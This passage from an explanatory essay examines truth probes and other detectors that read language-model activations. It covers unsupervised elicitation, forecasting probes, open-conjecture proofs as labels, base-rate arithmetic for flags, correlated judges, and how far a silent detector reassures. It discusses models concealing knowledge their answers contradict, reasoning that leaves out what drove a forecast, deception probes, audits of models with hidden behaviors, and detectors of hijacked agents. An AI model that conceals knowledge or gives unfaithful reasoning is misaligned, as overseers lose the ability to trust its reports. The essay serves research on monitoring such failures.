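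The methods failed for different reasons. Those without labels found whatever feature was most prominent, which depended partly on the balance of the training data. The easy-to-hard probe also found the most prominent feature, but it avoided the problem with data balance. How well it transferred depended on the model. Neither approach taught a method when to be unsure.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining training losses or directions. One probe minimized both the CCS loss on the hard questions and the ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones. Others pooled 128 or 256 directions, some random and some from PCA, giving more weight to those that agreed with the group or did well on the easy questions. The pooled PCA probes were the only method whose predictions on the political claims matched the claims' accuracy better than their political leaning. But they failed on the explicit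 comments and the unbalanced commands, and one version ranked the mathematics solutions poorly in the mixed test. Without the hidden labels, nobody could have known which datasets to trust them on.

Some of these scores are slightly too high, because the researchers used the hidden labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe. On the other hand, a few of the tests are artificial. Mathematics and political opinions look so different that CCS mainly separated one kind of text from the other. The study imitates the messiness of unlabelled questions, but people can easily check the mathematics, and the models had never been trained for human approval. The study therefore can't show whether a probe would reveal knowledge that such training had kept out of a model's answers.

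### A task on which models beat people

In the experiments so far, people could have answered the hard questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) included one task that people do badly. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to choose the one more likely to be by a man. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so there was an answer key. Five people hired for the study, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, were right 60% of the time.

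The method works with the model's outputs instead of its activations. It starts by labelling a few examples at random, then adds and revises labels one at a time to find a set with a high score:

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label when it sees all the others as worked examples. I counts contradictions, such as labeling post A as more likely than post B to be by a man and also labeling B as more likely than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two. A set of labels scores well if it seems to follow a single idea that the model already has. The researchers then give the model these labels as worked examples or train it on them.

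This approach reached 80% accuracy on the blog posts, the same as using the correct labels. Human labels were much less useful, because people labeled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly.

The result is good evidence that a model can contain more knowledge of a subject than its supervisors have, and that researchers can elicit this knowledge without labels. It is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing from the model's ordinary answers. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that just asking the same model gave about 75% accuracy, compared with the 65% originally reported. Worked examples with correct labels gave about 78%, and simple bootstrapping closed the gap between 75% and 78%. They suspect that a stray space at the end of the original prompts explains part of the lower reported figure. When they ran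 the published code for the original method, its labels reached about 65% accuracy on the blog posts and then fell to about 60%.

If a model already answers correctly 75% of the time, an internal reading has little to add. Guessing an author's gender is also an odd substitute for judging a proof step. A model is likely to learn to guess gender from predicting text, because the relevant habits of style appear in millions of texts, many by people who mention their gender. Training for human approval is also unlikely to favor a particular wrong answer, since people have no firm view about the author's gender for most of the posts.

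Wen and colleagues also compared their method with CCS on three other tasks. Their method scored 77% on mathematics solutions, compared with 67% for CCS, 91% on common misconceptions, compared with 63%, and 68% on which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, compared with 53%. CCS scored lower even though they had used the answers to pick its best layer and sign. The 91% may be too high because, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the rules about which labels contradict each other gave away some of the answers on that task. These results show that reading a model's activations is not always more accurate than using its outputs.

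Wen and colleagues showed a case where such methods have to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and accuracy was no higher than guessing. The model surely represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing connected that to "better". A search without labels can find only an idea that is already prominent for the model on the task. If a model weakly represents whether a proof step is valid, and strongly represents how readers are likely to receive it, the search will probably find the second.

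### Forecasts that events settle later

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but later events show whether it was right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast the news. The model reads a question and a few articles, writes out its reasoning, and states an answer with a probability that it is right. Using questions whose outcomes had since become known, the researchers fitted probes to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would turn out to be correct.

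The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than the model's stated confidence did. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76. But the probe's probabilities were closer to the truth. When the model stated a probability of 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time. To summarize such gaps, the researchers grouped answers by probability, compared each group's average probability with the share that were right, and averaged the differences. The result was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. On two general-purpose models, the probe had a larger advantage, though part of it may have come from answers the models had already drafted in their reasoning:

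| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Average gap, probe | Average gap, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

When Sarfati and colleagues removed attempts with such leaks, the AUROC advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air (0.110) but not for GLM-4.7-Flash (0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

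The probes' better probabilities may come more from the labels than from the activations. The probes learned how often answers are right from thousands of questions with known answers, while the stated confidence was not corrected in this way. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the researchers did correct the stated confidence. For a model trained to state its confidence well, the corrected figures had a slightly smaller average gap than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe still ranked the answers better than any other measure (0.929 against 0.865).

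The forecasting probe also probably didn't detect whether a given answer was correct. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, already reached about 0.76. At that point the activations are the same for every attempt at a question, so they can reflect only how likely the model is to get that question right. Whether the articles contained the answer probably explains much of this score, since the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and about 30% of the time when they didn't. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts a model's success from activations before it starts to answer. Such predictions are useful for deciding which answers to check, but they don't identify a false answer among several to the same question.

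The second part of the study is about influences that the written reasoning leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt and asked the question again. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it does between two attempts at the same prompt. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107, compared with 50% expected by chance.

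The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. The forecast is part of the stated answer, so anyone who runs both prompts can see the change without looking at the activations. The probe agreed with the answer, but the reasoning did not reflect the change. Some of the 107 cases may also be due to chance, because each probability is an average of only three attempts. The model was more likely to mention the influence of misleading evidence. When the researchers added an invented article, 81% of the forecasts followed and cited it, and only 2.5% followed it without mentioning it.

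Forecasting matches superhuman content in timing better than any other test here, because no evaluator knows the answer when the model responds. But events eventually settle every forecasting question, and the forecasting model learned from the outcomes. Training therefore rewarded it for being right rather than convincing, so it had little reason to learn the rule an evaluator would use to judge answers.

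### Proofs of open problems as late labels

Mathematics is now a similar source of labels, and is closer to the disputed proof step. AI systems have begun to settle open problems in large numbers, and many of the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A conjecture that nobody could judge in 2025 may therefore have a definite answer in 2026.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a truth probe against such proofs. The closest work uses a model's stated confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis and state the probability that it would settle each one. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its probabilities averaged 0.617, but it settled only nine, or about 10%. Although far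 too high, the probabilities ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The labels record whether the model settled each conjecture, not whether the conjecture is true. Other researchers settled three more after the forecasts, and 75 were still open when the study ended.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) provides a better set of statements for testing truth probes. It contains 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, all written in Lean, which models tried to prove or disprove. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147. Each proof or disproof labels a conjecture true or false, so researchers could use these labels to test any model whose activations they can read. They could choose a model whose training data ends before the proofs appeared, have it judge each settled conjecture, take a probe's reading, and check which was right when the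 model's answer and the probe disagreed.

The test would be small. If the probe and the answer disagreed on 20% of the 147 conjectures, that would be about 29 cases. If the probe were right in 18 of them, its success rate would be 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 80%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Larger budgets should produce more labels. On a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, the best model settled 44% at $200 per conjecture.

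The labeled conjectures would also be a biased sample, because only those that a model managed to settle have labels. A probe might work on these and fail on the rest, which are closer to questions that nobody can check. A few people also proposed many of the conjectures (one mathematician proposed 37%), so the wording might partly predict the answers, and the test would need a wording-only comparison like Garg's.

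A computer-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, while the probe is applied to an English sentence. Khaitan and colleagues found two conjectures that the model had settled only because their wording left out a condition. In one, setting a certain quantity to zero made an equation trivial. A probe that classified the intended conjecture correctly could be marked wrong in such a case. For some harder results, the Lean proof also assumes geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Adamczewski expects fewer such problems with whole-number sequences, because their definitions are simple, but thinks at least some of the 492 statements are probably wrong.

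All of these labels apply to whole conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, suggests a way to label single steps. Its proof auditors are instructed to locate the earliest decisive failure as precisely as possible. With enough audited proofs, researchers could test whether a probe's reading falls at the step where the proof fails, and whether it falls even if the model answers YES when asked about that step.

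## What a flag or a silence is worth when the tool is unvalidated

Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers, and a detector flags those that the internal reading seems to contradict. The model got 9,800 right. Another 100 are concealed errors, where the answer is wrong although the activations contain the right one. The detector should find these. The last 100 are sincere errors, where the activations agree with the wrong answer. The detector flags 80% of the concealed errors and 5% of everything else.

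| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed errors | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Sincere errors | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Right answers | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, mark concealed errors. The detector catches 80% of the 100 concealed errors, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 answers, which adds 495 false alarms. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. Errors make up 2% of all the answers and about 1.2% of the unflagged ones (115 of 9,425). Most of the unflagged errors are sincere, so a better detector would hardly help. One that flagged every concealed error and nothing else would still leave 100 errors among 9,900 unflagged answers, or 1.0%.

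With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detector raises 2,060 flags, and the same 80 concealed errors make up about 4% of them. The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds of a concealed error start at 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 16 to 99 if the tool flags 80% of concealed errors and 5% of other answers, but only to 4 to 99 if it flags 20% of other answers.

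The same arithmetic applies when security agencies screen employees with the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as heart rate during questioning. A table in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives results for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research supports. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, it catches two spies. Passing the test then lowers the probability that someone is a spy from 0.10% to 0.08%.

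AI detectors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for faulty citations. If 2% of citations are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms, so a flag only doubles the odds that a citation is faulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. The kind of harmless case mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. True alerts made up 11.7% of all alerts when the harmless cases were all ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. For a truth probe, the hard cases might be right answers that the model is unsure of or gives while playing a role.

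### When nobody can measure the rates

On superhuman content, nobody can sort the answers into concealed errors, sincere errors and right answers, so nobody can measure the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. A developer can still count the flags, and would notice the difference between 575 and 2,060. But the count doesn't determine what a flag means. Each of these situations produces 575 flags from 10,000 answers:

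| Concealed errors | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are concealed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 2.9% | 52% |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 100 | 5.75% | 5.75% | 1% |

In the last row, a flag is no evidence of a concealed error, because the detector flags concealed errors no more often than other answers. The developer would see the same number of flags in all three cases.

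Figures from questions that people can check may be badly wrong for superhuman content. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how much the share of correct flags can change between datasets. On two datasets where real cases were common, an average of 95.5% of one detector's flags were right. On a third, where about 10% of cases were real, only 18.3% were right. A calculation like the one above predicted 17.7% for the third dataset, so the arithmetic works well when we know how common real cases are and how often the detector errs, but we know neither for superhuman content.

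The error rates also change with the material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe for deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. A developer can't pick probes that way without knowing what type of deception to expect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting for a judge's errors only where the calibration data cover the new cases, and otherwise reporting a range. Here the range would run from 1% to at least 52%, which is too wide to be very useful.

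Experiments with hidden labels narrow the range only to the extent that their questions resemble those whose answers nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may otherwise fail without anyone knowing. Their example is a search for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method doesn't work, the search finds nothing, just as it would if there were no such systems.

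### Why several readings may count as one

A developer could use three weak detectors and act only when all three agree, but how much this helps depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each flags 80% of the 100 concealed errors and 5% of the other 9,900 answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three flag about 51 of the concealed errors (0.8³ of 100) and about one of the other answers (0.05³ of 9,900), so an answer flagged by all three has a 98% chance of being a concealed error. If they always make the same mistakes, they act as a single detector, and the chance is still 14%.

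Even a little dependence between the detectors' false alarms removes much of the benefit of their agreement. Suppose each detector still has a 5% false-alarm rate, but some feature of the wording sets off all three on 0.5% of the answers that are not concealed errors, and their other false alarms are independent. All three then flag about 50 more answers by mistake, besides the 51 concealed errors, and the chance that an answer flagged by all three is a concealed error falls from 98% to about 50%.

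Different readings of one model can be wrong together for several reasons. Two probes fitted on the same labels share any ambiguity in those labels, such as the aliasing Jayabahu describes, where the labels don't separate truth from the expected answer. A probe and a written explanation taken from the same activations will both miss whatever the model computes elsewhere. A prominent feature of the prompt can also mislead methods that have little else in common, as the professor's opinion did in the tests by Canavan and colleagues.

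The best measurements of this effect come from language models that judge texts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, summarize it as

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. These judges differ in their weights and often in their training, so several readings of the same activations are probably at least as dependent.

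Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models share far fewer errors with small open models than with each other. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. So a reading that makes different errors can be useful even if it is less accurate. But the researchers identified the shared errors using a small set of trusted labels, which a developer wouldn't have for superhuman content.

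Medical researchers have long tried to estimate tests' error rates from agreement alone when no test can diagnose a condition with certainty. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns of results, and because the patterns' shares add up to 1, only seven of the shares are independent. If the tests err independently, there are also seven unknowns: how common the condition is, and each test's detection rate and false-alarm rate. Researchers can then solve for the unknowns, although, as in CCS, the two groups (here, people with and without the condition) may be swapped.

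Any allowance for dependence adds at least an eighth unknown. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) found that the data no longer gave a unique estimate when tests were based on the same biological principle. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that assuming independence anyway biases the estimates. The problem also arises with AI judges. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) lists every set of error rates that fits the observed votes, and the list includes both independent and correlated errors.

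### What silence can't prove

In October 2026, a theoretical paper gave a general reason why finding nothing proves less than finding something. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes an observer by its partition, which sorts situations into groups that the observer can't tell apart. Let φ(s) be a model's activations in situation s, and p the output of a probe that reads them. Then

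if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

A probe is a fixed calculation on a model's activations, so it can give different outputs only if the activations differ. But it can also give the same output for different activations.

The earlier two-number probe, which adds the numbers and subtracts 3, can miss a difference that the model represents. If a valid proof step produces (3, 1) and a flawed one produces (1, 3), the probe scores both at 1, while a probe that subtracted the second number from the first would score them 2 and −2. A real linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it gives the same score to a vast number of different activations. Mahran concludes that a probe can prove absence only if it preserves everything in the representation it reads, and only for that representation.

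The argument is correct, but each half needs a qualification. Two different sentences almost always produce slightly different activations, so a probe's output can easily differ for reasons unrelated to truth. The difference is informative only if it recurs across many true and false statements that are otherwise alike. Mahran's partitions are exact, and the paper leaves open how far the results extend to noisy, graded distinctions.

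The absence of a flag can be evidence that an answer conceals no error, but it isn't proof. Among the 10,000 answers, it lowers the chance of a concealed error from 1% to about 0.2%. That reduction depends on the 80% detection rate, so if the rate is unknown, we can't tell how much reassurance to take from the absence of a flag.

The same theory gives a test for adding a reading, which is whether it separates two situations that no existing reading separates. In Mahran's example, one judge sees only the final answer of a worked solution, and another sees only whether the reasoning is valid. Together they can tell apart a sound solution and a flawed one that reach the same answer, which a second copy of the first judge couldn't do. (A second noisy judge might still help by averaging out random errors, which the theory doesn't model.)

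### Responding to a flag

A developer who sees a flag can question the model further, look for a narrower question whose answer someone can check, or decide not to rely on the answer. These three responses require very different things from the detector.

A flag needs the least accuracy when it is used to prompt further questioning, because the follow-up can catch false alarms. Flagged answers only need to be wrong more often than the others. Even with the 20% false-alarm rate, about one flagged answer in 21 is wrong, compared with one in 50 among all the answers. But the follow-up has to be able to show whether the flag was right. The National Research Council notes that doctors can use imperfect screening tests because a more accurate test often exists for patients who test positive. No such test existed for the polygraph, and nobody has one for a model's beliefs.

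Questioning also works best on honest models. In *Pando* (2026), an investigator tried to predict a model's decisions from ten examples of its behavior, with or without tools for examining its internals. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as every internal method. When its explanations were missing or misleading, internal access helped, but only if the tool isolated what drove the decisions. Mahran argues that asking a model to explain itself adds no independent evidence if the model controls both the explanation and the answer. A probe does add independent evidence, provided the model can't shape the activations that the probe reads.

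Where possible, it is better to follow up a flag with a narrower question that can be checked without the probe. If a probe's reading drops at one step of a long proof, the developer can ask for a version of that step that a computer can check, or test whether a consequence of it holds for small numbers. The probe still has to point to the right step, but a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary check. If the consequence fails, the step is wrong, whatever the probe's error rates are. The step could still be wrong if the consequence holds, though a complete computer-checked proof would show that it is right. This approach doesn't work for many claims, such as a forecast about the next fifty years, because people can't check any part of them now.

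Discarding flagged answers requires the most from the tool, because no later check recovers the right answers it flags by mistake. Suppose the user gains 1 unit from relying on a right answer and loses C units from relying on a wrong one. In the first example, 490 of the flagged answers are right and 85 are wrong, so the user is better off discarding them if C is more than about 6. Among the unflagged answers, 9,310 are right and 115 are wrong, so the user shouldn't rely on those either if C is more than about 81.

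The flag therefore affects the decision only when C is between 6 and 81. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the range shrinks to between 20 and 78. With a worthless detector, both limits are 49, so the range disappears. When a mistake would be catastrophic, the absence of a flag from this detector is not a good enough reason to use an answer that nobody can check.

### Flags as leads

An unvalidated detector can be worth using to direct attention because its leads can be checked later. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this approach to written explanations of activations. The company's researchers try to corroborate findings by other methods before fully trusting them. In their test on the faulty version of Claude Haiku 3.5, auditors identified the cause of the fault 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them.

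Other evidence on such tools is less encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools such as activation oracles have not clearly helped automated investigators. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests investigators on models with hidden behaviors, found that noisy tools can distract investigators from approaches that would have worked. On one group of models, two of the tools lowered the investigator's success rate by 5 and 11 percentage points. Accurate evidence didn't always help either. In one case, summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery and missed the hidden behavior.

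A detector can also produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to pictures of people. The paper points out that probes and other internal tools can also yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The truth probes that Bao and colleagues tested passed a check of this kind, scoring close to chance on a randomized model. The check is easy to run, but it rules out only this one kind of false finding, and a probe that tracked the expected answer instead of the truth would also pass it.

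The more serious danger is that people will trust the silence. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could create a "false sense of security" and lead agencies to relax other precautions, such as repeating background investigations. A developer whose detector rarely raises a flag might similarly do less to check proofs or test the model in other ways. That would be a mistake in the first example, where 115 of the 200 errors have no flag.

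On balance, the case for using flags as leads is good when someone can follow them up and the other checks continue. It is much weaker for superhuman content, where many leads would stay unresolved and people might treat the flags as findings. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also recommends auditing a random sample of cases, which would guard against some of this. If a developer uses part of the checking budget on randomly chosen unflagged answers, it will start to find errors that the detector misses, at least among the answers that someone can check.
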